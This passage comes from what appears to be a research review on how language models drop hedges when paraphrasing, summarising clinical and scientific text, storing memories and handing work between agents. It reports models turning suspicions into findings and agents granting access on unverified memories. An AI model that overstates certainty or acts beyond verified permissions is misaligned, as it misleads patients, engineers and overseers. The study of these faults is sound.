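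Later passes raised certainty less than the first, but their effects added up. The first pass raised certainty in 20% of sentences, and the share reached 40% after five passes. Each later pass therefore raised about 7% of the remaining sentences, net of any that reverted, because 0.8 × 0.93⁴ is about 0.60. If every pass had raised 20% of the remaining sentences and none had reverted, the share would have been 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

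In one chain of rewrites, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Few readers would object to the first change, but the last version states a suspicion as a finding. A program that compares each version only with the previous one might miss small changes like these, so comparing each version with the original is safer.

X-ray sentences may have kept changing because they have more hedges to weaken. They contained 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the findings. The researchers don't treat this as proof, because the two kinds of text differ in many other ways and because they chose half of the X-ray sentences for sounding uncertain.

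### Length, journalism and other explanations

Shortening explains only part of the rise in certainty, since news rewriting still had an effect after Belem and colleagues controlled for length. The models might also be imitating journalists, who often write "scientists have discovered". The dataset includes real news sentences about the same findings, and the judge marked a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. This comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the models. The journalists had different instructions and more context, and the dataset was filtered to keep findings that closely matched their news versions, which may have excluded some of the worst human distortions. Imitating journalists also wouldn't explain the changes in ordinary paraphrases.

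Another possibility is that hedged sentences have more room to become certain than to become doubtful. To test this, the researchers compared the least certain quarter of source sentences with the most certain quarter. If models changed certainty at random, rises in the first group should roughly balance falls in the second. For scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but the models lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. For X-ray sentences, models raised certainty in 25% to 30% of the least certain group and usually lowered it in less than 16% of the most certain group. Llama was the exception on both kinds of text. Claude and Gemini raised certainty in about 20% of the findings that already sounded very certain, for example by changing "show" to "demonstrate".

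Belem and colleagues found almost no sign that models strengthen the claims they agree with and weaken the others. They asked the models how far they supported or opposed each scientific claim, then compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, whereas this kind of bias would produce a positive correlation.

When the researchers made the models always take the most probable token (greedy decoding, or temperature 0), the rate of changes in the scientific tasks went up by 9% to 20%, so the changes did not come from the randomness with which models normally pick tokens. Most of the additional changes made the wording more certain. The more certain wording therefore often seems to be the one to which the model gives the highest probability.

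### Asking the model to keep the certainty

None of the prompts so far mentioned certainty. For the two scientific tasks, Belem and colleagues also added three instructions, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (invent content), and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the average share of changed sentences fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

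The third instruction, which was about certainty, had the clearest effect on whether paraphrases sounded more or less certain than the originals. The first two instructions reduced the share that sounded more certain only slightly, from 26.7% to 24.6%, and the third reduced it to 19.4%. By then, increases and decreases in certainty were about equally common.

Equal numbers of rises and falls are good for someone who cares about the average over thousands of rewrites, but they help less when a customer reads one sentence about one crash, because about 40% of rewrites still differed from their source. Some of those differences must be judge errors, but most are not if the false-alarm rate is near the 13% found earlier.

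### Whole abstracts and reports

Because people usually ask for rewrites of whole documents rather than single sentences, Belem and colleagues had the models paraphrase or summarise 500 abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in common use, and rewrite the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. Of the abstract claims that the judge could match to one in the new text, 15% to 25% changed in certainty, depending on the model. Increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In the X-ray reports, 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty, probably in part because most sentences in a report are plain descriptions without hedges.

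These are the least reliable figures in the study, because nobody has validated the whole-document judge against human readers. They also exclude any claim that a model omitted. If a summary of the server incident never mentions the leak, the figures don't count the lost hedge, and the engineer's manager won't know that a leak was possible.

Published abstracts may show a similar trend. *SciZoom* (2026) counted ten hedging words, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", in abstracts on machine learning and language processing. Their frequency fell by about 23%, from 1.88 per 1,000 words before language models came into wide use to 1.45 afterwards. We would expect this if authors let models polish their drafts, but the count can't separate those authors from the rest, and researchers in a fast-moving field may be hedging less for other reasons.

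### Overgeneralising is a different fault

A rewrite can overstate a claim even if it keeps the hedge. For example, "The leak possibly caused last night's crash" might become "This library possibly makes servers crash", which extends the claim to other servers and other nights. Rewriting it as "The leak caused last night's crash" drops the hedge without broadening the claim.

The two faults can add up. Evidence that makes a leak 42% likely to be the cause of one crash gives much weaker support to a general claim about the library, so a "possibly" that suited the original claim may be too confident for the wider one.

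Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied this widening in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for changes from specific participants to a whole category of people, from the past tense to the present, and from a description to a recommendation. One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the dose and the 26 weeks.

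Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised all 100, between 65 and 80 of its summaries had one, depending on the prompt. Generalised conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 than in the original abstracts. For the Claude models, the difference was between −1 and 20 points. These models are old, so the rates matter less than the kind of error.

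For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles on this measure. However, specialists wrote them for other specialists, and a university press office might not have done as well.

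None of these figures measures how often hedges were dropped. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the widened claims often contained words such as "suggests" and "may", so a program that only checked for hedges would have passed many of them. Widening is easier to identify than a change in certainty. A third coder agreed closely with the original two (kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement), whereas people comparing the certainty of two sentences agreed only weakly.

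Part of that agreement may arise because the measure depends heavily on tense. For the four older models, the number of summaries counted as newly overgeneralised equalled the number that had moved from the past tense to the present. Many people would accept "Coffee does not increase extra heartbeats" as an ordinary way to report "coffee did not increase extra heartbeats in this trial", although the first claims more.

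No journal seems to have published a formal reply to the study, but Grawitch's blog post about it, *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, makes the related objection that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. A reader who wants to know what a trial means for patients today may need a broader statement than one who wants a record of the trial. Peters and Chin-Yee partly agree, since they accept that broad claims can be justified and didn't check whether the evidence supported them. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get claims no broader than the source's.

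*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) treats the strength of a claim separately from the support for it. If a cautious author wrote "may" about something well established, a rewrite that says "is" could be closer to the truth. But when a model has only the sentence itself, nothing in it shows whether the hedge was unnecessary, so keeping hedges seems the better default.

The findings on temperature seem to conflict. One study found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, which allows more randomness, while Belem and colleagues found that changes in certainty were more common at temperature 0. The studies used different models and measured different faults, so they could both be right, but lowering the temperature isn't a reliable way to make a summary cautious.

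The findings on prompts also conflict. Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The instruction to preserve certainty helped, perhaps because it specified what to keep. A general request for accuracy doesn't specify that the tense or the number of participants matters.

*Generics in science communication* offers one possible reason why models widen claims. Language models rated scientific conclusions, including broad ones with no stated limits, more highly than either laypeople or scientists did. A model that treats a broad conclusion as credible may be less likely to restrict it. This explanation needs a direct test, since how strongly the models supported a particular claim didn't predict how they changed its certainty.

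### Clinical summaries

Dropping "possible" from "possible pneumonia" may lead a clinician to start treatment straight away instead of ordering another scan. For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical texts from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A rule-based program found 9,184 pairs of a medical condition and a phrase that gave its status. The researchers sorted the phrases into five levels, which were absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and still to be checked. Three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, then summarised each text for the next clinician and rewrote it for the patient.

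With ordinary prompts, the models kept 33% to 55% of the conditions. Of those, 34% to 46% kept the same level of certainty, 38% to 45% lost their hedging phrase and counted as definite statements, and 1% to 2% became more doubtful. Claude Haiku 4.5's versions for patients kept 33% of the conditions and the original level of certainty for 34% of those, so about 11% of the original conditions appeared with their certainty unchanged.

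These losses look large compared with the other study, where 25% to 30% of the least certain X-ray sentences became more certain. The counting method may explain some of the difference. More than a third of the pairs were denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which express no doubt that a rewrite could remove. The list of denial phrases includes "no" and "absent" but omits "not". Du and colleagues probably used the same lists to check the models' output, though they don't say so. If they did, "you do not have pneumonia" would count as having lost its denial phrase. "You may have pneumonia" might be missed too, because the full list has "may be" and "may represent" but not "may have".

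Versions for patients probably use such everyday wording more often than summaries for clinicians do, which weakens the finding that the patient versions preserved certainty less well. Two reviewers also found that only 82% of a sample of the original pairs were correct.

The evidence that a better prompt helps is more convincing, because outputs with and without it were scored by the same method. Du and colleagues told the models to add nothing to the source and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. The share of conditions at the right level rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, with larger gains in the summaries for clinicians. The highest share was still only 62.5%.

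When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified 78.4% of 500 phrases by level of certainty, and did worst on the "possible" level. It ranked two phrases in the right order 86% of the time, but five phrases only 48% of the time. So the model could probably have identified at least some of the hedges that were lost.

### From conversation to written notes

A rewrite of speech can contain fewer hedges than the original and still convey about the same uncertainty. For example, "I guess it's, like, maybe the leak" has several hedges, while "the leak may be the cause" has one. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), shortening the transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to remove conversational hedges and add a smaller number of formal ones. A simple count of hedges would show a loss even where one formal hedge had replaced several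 spoken ones.

Some doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared such drafts with the notes that clinicians approved. Clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381 in the passages they replaced. Of the 62,811 replaced passages, 4,803 went from no hedges to at least one, and 3,135 went from at least one to none. Another 84% had no hedges before or after the edit, and the rest had hedges both times.

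The clinicians' edits therefore made the notes more cautious overall, possibly because the drafts had left out some of the doubts voiced in the consultation. But the study compared the drafts with the final notes, not with what the doctor and patient had said, so the clinicians may also have added doubts that nobody had voiced.

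## Do hedges survive later turns, stored memory and handoffs between agents?

If a model tells the engineer that a leak "possibly" caused the crash, the "possibly" could disappear when the engineer asks more questions, when the chat product saves a note about the crash for next week, or when another AI agent takes over the repair. Researchers have mostly measured this loss in stored memory. Studies of conversation tend to track answers, token probabilities or stated percentages instead of the hedging words, and much of the work on handoffs is argument without measurements.

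### Confidence over several turns

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether a model grows more confident just from seeing its earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then asked for a final answer, showing the model either its first answer or "xx" instead. The second message also contained advice from an invented adviser model with a stated accuracy. In some versions, they left the adviser's answer blank too.

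Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its confidence was 0.21 too high on average, compared with 0.001 when the answer was hidden. Rereading its own answer gave the model no new evidence to justify the higher confidence.

On an easy question, Gemma replaced a visible wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying. When the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%), so repetition doesn't explain Gemma's tendency to keep its own visible answers either. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see.

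This study measured confidence from token probabilities, and the visible answer was always a plain "My answer is b". The result shows that a model becomes more confident in its own unhedged answer when that answer appears in its input. A visible "possibly b" might have had a smaller effect, but the study didn't test this.

Models that state their confidence as a percentage show no consistent rise in confidence over successive turns. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted an increase over five turns, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed by less than one point. The test had only 15 observations per model. On factual and technical questions, all three models started at about 98% to 100%, so their confidence had almost no room to rise. Most of Claude's fall was on open-ended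 questions, where its confidence dropped from about 87% to 78%.

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested models with a series of hints, some informative and some useless. Informative hints changed confidence more often, but stated confidence sometimes rose after a useless one, apparently just because the conversation had continued. A measure based on whether the model judged that it had enough information to answer did better, because it fell after useless hints.

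Different measures of confidence can move in opposite directions in the same conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) recorded four measures on the same transcripts. As the user kept talking, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell, even when its accuracy was steady or rising, while the probability of the tokens in its answer often rose. When asked whether its answer was true, the model gave "true" about the same probability as before, unless the user had suggested a wrong answer. The fall in stated confidence was mostly limited to this small model, but two studies that use different measures can report opposite trends without either being wrong.

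Tran also collected 81 wrong answers that Qwen had kept when asked the same question again. Repeating the question further corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. A new chat removes the model's earlier replies, so these errors probably came from what the model had learned in training rather than from those replies.

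None of these studies scores hedging words in ordinary replies. Tran's prompts asked for confidence in a separate field, so a model could report 70% on every turn while its prose went from "possibly the leak" to "the leak". The user can also drop the hedge, for example if the engineer replies "OK, how do I fix the leak?" The model can then answer the question as asked or point out that the cause is still uncertain. Tran tested a related case in which the user says "Yes, that's correct" and found that agreement rarely changed the answer. The study didn't check whether agreement changed the wording.

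### Assumptions made early in a task

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split the instructions for six tasks, including writing code and solving maths problems, into short pieces. A simulated user gave the model at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

In the code and maths tasks, models often proposed a full solution before they had the information they needed. Conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi suggest that models guess missing details in early solutions, then fail to discard those guesses when the user supplies the real details. They didn't control when the first attempt came, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of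 problem that prompt an early attempt.

In a second, stronger comparison, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received a list of all the requirements in one message, but only 76.6 when it received the same list at the end of a conversation that had introduced them piecemeal. The earlier turns, which included the model's own attempts, must therefore have lowered the score.

The study scores only the answers and doesn't record whether a model first wrote "I'll assume the input is sorted" or assumed it silently. Only in the first case would later treating the assumption as confirmed by the user count as dropping a hedge. Laban and Hayashi's "hedging" category covers replies that give several conditional answers, such as one distance if a dog started at the house and another if it started at the park, so a single answer with "probably" in it wouldn't count. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the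 size of the drop may have changed.

### Which stored memories lose their hedges

Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to turn conversations into short stored facts. In a later conversation, a model receives the stored fact without the original remark. If the remark was "a leak possibly caused the crash" and the product stored "a leak caused the crash", the model can't tell that the claim was hedged.

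FACTWASH (Kwon) reports what was wrong with stored memories that a person judged likely to mislead a later reader. Of 20 such memories from conversational hearsay, 11 (55%) had lost a hedge, a source, a negation or a limit on the claim's scope. Of 29 from business email, only two (7%) had. The other 27 email memories were false, invented or inferred. For example, an email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, and the stored memory was that Lynn works with Steve in logistics.

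The share of all memories that lose a qualification is much lower. The two email cases came from 94 usable memories, or about 2%, even though the sample over-represented memories that FACTWASH had flagged. If the 20 bad conversational memories belong to the set of 44 real ones that Kwon uses elsewhere in the paper, which seems likely, the share among those 44 was 25%. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon restates the result as 55% of *writes* from conversational hearsay, omitting the word "bad", which makes the loss sound about twice as common as it probably was.

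Kwon wrote the conversational sources to contain hearsay, so ordinary chats would probably have a lower rate. Kwon also sampled and labelled the two sets differently. The data support a difference between hearsay and business email but don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

Kwon also ran an unmodified copy of mem0 on ten hedged or second-hand remarks. mem0 stored something for eight, and FACTWASH flagged five of those. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the flagged share runs from 31% to 86%. A flag is also weaker evidence than a person's judgement, since about a quarter of flags on real memories are false alarms. One of five confidently sourced controls was flagged too, because the word "record" in "system of record" triggered the detector.

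In one run, mem0 was given the remark "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" and stored that Alice had been promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026. The memory omitted that this was a rumour and added a date that wasn't in the remark. In another run, mem0 stored nothing for the same remark.

### What an agent does with a memory that has lost its hedge

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested whether the lost wording affects decisions. An AI agent received a stored claim that Alice was an admin, although she was only allowed to view files, and then had to grant, deny or escalate a series of access requests. When the claim was stated without a hedge, all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. The agents granted everything an admin could have, so the exact figure mainly reflects the mix of requests.

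With "Alice is probably an admin", the two Claude models granted none of the requests, and the other three granted 24% to 40%. "Reportedly" had almost no effect. Four models still granted 81%, and Llama 3.1 70B granted 68%. Falsely attributing the plain statement to a "system of record" did not change the results either. The models therefore responded to how certain the claim sounded and mostly ignored where it came from.

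The agents' explanations suggest different reasons for ignoring "reportedly". GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt when they granted a request, and sometimes shortened "reportedly an admin" to "an admin". Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted in 18 of 19 cases that nobody had verified the clearance, but granted the request anyway, which is another case of a doubt appearing in a model's text without affecting its decision. These counts are rough because they come from a keyword search.

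The memory products mem0 and LangMem turned every tested version of a casual remark about Alice into a flat statement, while a store that kept the original words did not. Most of the versions were second-hand reports, such as "a user mentioned Alice was promoted", so this is better evidence that the products drop sources than that they drop "probably". A third product, Zep, turned 11 of 12 rumours into flat statements, but none of 12 remarks with "probably".

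Instructing the memory system to preserve the speaker's certainty cut wrong grants on hearsay from 45% to 10% and raised the share of requests that the agent escalated from 35% to 70%. Memories of confident statements stayed confident, and the agent continued to act on them. Adding the word "unverified" to mem0's flat records was less effective, reducing wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Kwon's explanation is that a hedge within the claim changes what it asserts, whereas a tag leaves a confident sentence intact and is easy to ignore.

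### A labelled field or a note in brackets

Kwon's follow-up experiment compared brackets with labelled fields, using 60 claims that each had a source and a degree of certainty. One version put the source and certainty in brackets, as in "A leak caused the crash (per the night engineer; unverified)", and the other put them on separate lines labelled "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compressed each note together with seven unrelated ones, into either 25 or 12 words. Each test ran three times.

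The same model then read only the compressed text and judged whether that text qualified the claim, stated it as fact, or left it out. The table combines results for both word limits.

| What happened to the claim | Haiku, field | Haiku, brackets | Sonnet, field | Sonnet, brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept with its uncertainty | 30.3% | 14.4% | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Stored as bare fact | 14.4% | 22.2% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
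| Forgotten | 55.3% | 63.3% | 35.8% | 34.2% |

The labelled field did better than brackets by about 15 percentage points on both models. With Haiku, it did better on 37 claims and worse on two, with 21 ties. With Sonnet, it did better on 30 and worse on eight, with 22 ties.

If the memory omits the leak, the next reader has to investigate again, but if it presents the leak as fact, the reader may not investigate at all. Haiku stored 32% of the claims it kept as bare fact when the uncertainty was in a field and 61% when it was in brackets. For Sonnet, the shares were 13% and 38%. These shares are the experiment's closest measure of how often hedges were dropped, although the models didn't keep exactly the same claims in both formats. About half of Haiku's overall gain came from omitting fewer claims, while Sonnet's came entirely from storing fewer as bare fact.

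In Kwon's first test, which had only ten claims, the field's advantage at these word limits was 3.7 points on both models, and the claims were almost evenly split between the formats. An earlier draft concluded that the effect disappeared when each claim counted once, and that only some Claude models showed it. Kwon withdrew both conclusions after the larger test. The second had seemed especially convincing because it held when a different judge rescored the results.

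Kwon wrote 50 of the 60 claims after seeing the first ten fail, which weakened the result. Kwon therefore wrote 60 more, published a prediction and a rule for judging it, and then ran the new claims once on Haiku. The field preserved uncertainty 28.6% of the time, compared with 13.1% for brackets. The field did better on 38 claims and brackets did better on one. The first result is therefore unlikely to have come from choosing convenient examples. However, Kwon wrote all the claims, and both models come from Anthropic.

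The reason the field works is less clear. Labels helped on both models, while lengthening a bracketed note with an irrelevant sentence helped on neither. Giving the uncertainty its own full sentence, as in "This came from the night engineer. It is unverified", worked much better than a shorter unbracketed phrase on Haiku, but hardly any better on Sonnet. Kwon couldn't detect a difference between full sentences and labelled fields on either model. Fields did worst when sources disagreed. If sales says one office owns an account and the account plan lists another, a single "SOURCE" line has to fit both.

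These retention rates come from fitting eight notes into 12 words, which leaves little more than a word per note. The field's advantage was small when the models had more space. But mem0 dropped hedges without such a tight limit, presumably because it asks a model to extract facts. Saving space and extracting facts may therefore be separate causes of lost hedges, and a format that helps with one might not help with the other.

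Kwon's two recommendations also conflict somewhat. A labelled "CERTAINTY" field survives compression better than brackets do, but it resembles the "unverified" tag that the access agents often ignored. The follow-up tested whether a reader could recover the uncertainty when asked about it, but not whether an agent would act on it. Until someone tests both together, the safer choice seems to be a full sentence that states the claim tentatively, such as "A leak may have caused the crash, but nobody has confirmed it". It avoids the brackets that compressed badly and puts the doubt in the claim itself.

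### Passing a choice without its margin

When one agent passes work to another, it often has to fill in a form. For example, an agent that diagnoses a server fault might send a repair agent the field "cause: memory leak". If the form has no place for "possibly", the first agent can't pass on its uncertainty, even if it has tracked it perfectly.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe the problem with an agent choosing among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. In another it gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If it always sends the most probable query, then

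choice(0.95, 0.03, 0.02) = choice(0.36, 0.34, 0.30) = query 1

The search tool receives the same text whether the choice was a near-tie or a clear decision, so any later check that looks only at the query must give the same verdict in both cases. Another agent may then trust a near-tie as if it had been a clear decision because it arrives as a valid command, which Shi and colleagues call "confidence laundering".

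The form provably loses information, but this needn't make the receiver overconfident. If the two cases are equally common and the probabilities are well calibrated, the first query is the right one about 65% of the time. A receiver that assumed this would be correct on average, though it couldn't tell which queries to double-check. Laundering occurs only if the receiver also trusts the query more than its accuracy justifies, and we need experiments to show that.

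Shi and colleagues' main experiment tests whether a receiver can recover the lost uncertainty. Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, used web search to answer 600 questions that required combining facts from several sources. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and labeled the question uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning. A separate predictor then tried to identify the uncertain questions from what Qwen passed on.

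The predictor had an AUROC of 0.618 when given only the final answer. Adding a numerical uncertainty score raised this to 0.667, adding a description of the uncertainty in words raised it to 0.785, and passing on part of the model's internal activations raised it to 0.874. Shi and colleagues use this to argue that agents should exchange such internal signals. The result is more encouraging for hedges than their argument suggests, because the description in words achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that the activations did, and any agent that reads text could use it.

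The accuracy figures are less impressive than the AUROCs. Under the paper's strict threshold, about 79% of the questions counted as highly uncertain. If the predictor was scored on the same labels, calling every question highly uncertain would have been about 79% accurate, which is better than using the final answer alone (70.3%) or the numerical score (76.7%) and about the same as using the description in words (79.2%). Only the internal activations did clearly better, at 89.3%. Shi and colleagues don't explain how they produced the score or the description, so a better-calibrated score might have worked much better.

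More importantly, the predictor only labelled questions and didn't decide whether to search again, ask the user or stop. The paper also has a chart in which several models are less overconfident when they receive an uncertainty signal, but it gives almost no detail about how the researchers ran that comparison. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a bare answer leaves out useful information, but gives much less support to the claim that agents would act better if they had that information.

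Kumaran and colleagues provide some evidence on that second point, because their made-up adviser gave answers with a stated accuracy. Gemma switched to the adviser's answer more often when that accuracy was higher, but it gave opposing advice far too much weight. When it couldn't see its first answer, its confidence changed by about 2.6 times as much as the evidence justified. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50% on a question with two options, no better than chance, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. Passing on a number can therefore influence the next model without making it respond appropriately.

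### When a model's guess comes back from a tool

An agent can also give a guess more weight because a tool returned it. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes an agent that asks a "risk expert" tool about a task. The tool is another language model, and it replies "High risk". The software adds this reply to the agent's context as a tool result, in the same form as a reading from a database, and the agent bases its recommendation on it. The paper uses the term "semantic laundering" for cases like this, where a weakly supported claim gains status by passing through a trusted interface, although nobody has made a new observation or applied a validated rule of inference.

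One proposal sorts tools into three classes. Some, such as sensors and database queries, observe the world. Others, such as a sorting program, compute something from existing observations. The rest, such as language models, generate claims, and a system shouldn't count their output as observation. Many agent frameworks don't record which class a tool belongs to.

Romanchuk and Bondar also present a theorem that such systems can't avoid circular justification. It assumes that a system treats the outputs of agents and tools as the same kind of statement, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets model-written statements affect which claims it accepts. A model's claim can then gain support from another model's claim, with no observation behind either. The theorem follows almost directly from these assumptions, so its importance depends on how often real systems satisfy them. Romanchuk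 and Bondar illustrate their case with short programs in the style of common frameworks but report no experiments, and they call it a position paper. A capable model might read "High risk", recognise it as another model's opinion, and discount it.

The argument also sets a strict standard for evidence. Suppose the first model gives the leak a probability of 0.42, and a second model blames the leak 80% of the time when a leak is the cause and 20% of the time when it isn't. If the second model blames the leak, the probability rises to

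(0.42 × 0.8) ÷ (0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2) = 0.74

So a second model's agreement can justify more certainty without any new observation of the server. But if both models have learned the same mistake, and the second would name the leak as the cause 80% of the time whatever the actual cause, the probability stays at 0.42. Romanchuk and Bondar don't count agreement between models as support in either case. That makes sense for a regulator who needs to trace a medical decision back to data, but the engineer would lose useful information when the models' errors are mostly independent.

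A test of Kwon's access agent in *Manufactured Confidence* gives some support to relying on an outside record. The agent had a false memory that Alice was an admin, but it also had access to a staff directory with her real permissions. All three models tested made the right decision every time. Without the directory, an instruction to distrust the memory had made the models escalate every request, even when the memory was correct. The directory was always right by design, so the test doesn't show what an agent would do if it were wrong or out of date.

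Memory stores don't fully fit any of the three classes. Looking up a stored claim is a database query, which Romanchuk and Bondar would normally count as observation. But if mem0 wrote the entry from a rumour, the query returns a model's rewrite of hearsay. Labelling the whole store unreliable would discount the entries that came from reliable sources, so the system would need to record the source and certainty of each entry.

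## Why are hedges dropped, and can models learn to keep them?

Models drop some hedges for simple reasons, such as a 12-word limit on a note or a form with no field for uncertainty. But they also drop hedges when they have room to keep them, and they leave most of their wrong answers unhedged. Researchers have therefore looked for causes in training. Most of their findings concern whether a model hedges at all, and applying them to hedges that a model writes and then drops requires a further argument.

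### What raters and reward models prefer

Developers first train a base model to predict text. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of answers and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose confident answers, the language model will learn to write them.

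Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in models from 2023 and earlier. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 generally used more hedges than boosters, while the versions trained on human feedback did the opposite. The researchers also used an open reward model to score reply openings, such as "I think it's", for questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

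This reward model scored plain openings highest, so a model trained with it would have some incentive to drop the hedge and write "the leak caused the crash" instead of "the leak possibly caused the crash". But the test used only the openings of very short replies. It doesn't show whether the reward model would prefer a long answer that hedges a claim once and later states it flatly over one that hedges it both times.

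The preference was much weaker in the reward model's training data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters may also have had good reason to reject some hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked models four-option questions, the models were right 32% of the time when they hedged and 53% when they used a booster. If hedged answers were also wrong more often in the raters' data, raters who cared only about accuracy would have chosen them less often.

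*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Tulu3-8B, after each of three training stages that followed the base model, using cMFG to score how well the model's wording matched its confidence. With the best of several prompts asking for uncertainty, the score rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.53 to 0.55. Without such a prompt, it was 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38. The later stages may have helped the model follow a request to hedge, but they didn't improve its unprompted hedging. Base versions of Qwen and Llama scored lower than their further-trained versions, with or without a prompt. So later training may make models hedge less often without making their wording a worse match for their confidence.

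### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks are much of the reason models guess when they are unsure. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly, a guess scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who tune their models to these tests will favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because they think a few extra tests for false statements can't outweigh all the others.

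The argument fits abstention better than hedging. If a grader checks only whether the date is right, "possibly 4 March" and "4 March" get the same score, so the test gives a model no incentive to drop or keep "possibly". A hedged answer loses points only if the grader treats it as no answer.

Experimental evidence suggests that right-or-wrong rewards encourage overconfidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On questions like those in its training, the model was then right 63.0% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.37. That error matches the share of answers it got wrong, which is what we would see if it claimed to be completely sure every time. The same was true on unfamiliar datasets, where it was right 53.9% of the time and had an error of 0.46.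 The base model was already badly overconfident, with an error of 0.40 on the unfamiliar datasets, so this training made the problem somewhat worse. The model stated its confidence as a number after each answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to hedging words like "possibly" within an answer.

### Conventions in the training text

A model might also drop hedges because it has learned from writers who do. Textbooks hedge less than research articles, and news stories often present a study's suggestion as a discovery.

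In the rewriting experiments by Belem and colleagues, the most probable wording was often the more certain one, whether or not the models agreed with the claim. This fits a learned habit of wording findings confidently. But all five models had been trained further after the base stage, so the habit could have come from raters rather than from base training.

Giving the same rewriting task to a base model and its further-trained version could help separate the effect of training text from that of raters and grading. If both models dropped hedges equally often, the training text would be the more likely cause. Base models have been found to use more hedges than boosters, but that doesn't settle the question, because a model can hedge often and still drop each hedge two sentences later. So far, the evidence for blaming raters and grading concerns whether models express doubt at all, while the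 evidence for blaming training text concerns dropped hedges whose origin is unclear.

### Better prompts

A remedy doesn't require knowing why models drop hedges. The simplest one is a prompt. When a model rewrites text, telling it to preserve the level of certainty reduces changes in that level. MetaFaith's prompts instead address how a model hedges its own answers. To create them, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write instructions that a model reads before the user's question. The most successful kind describes the model as good at judging how reliable its own thoughts are and gives examples of hedging phrases.

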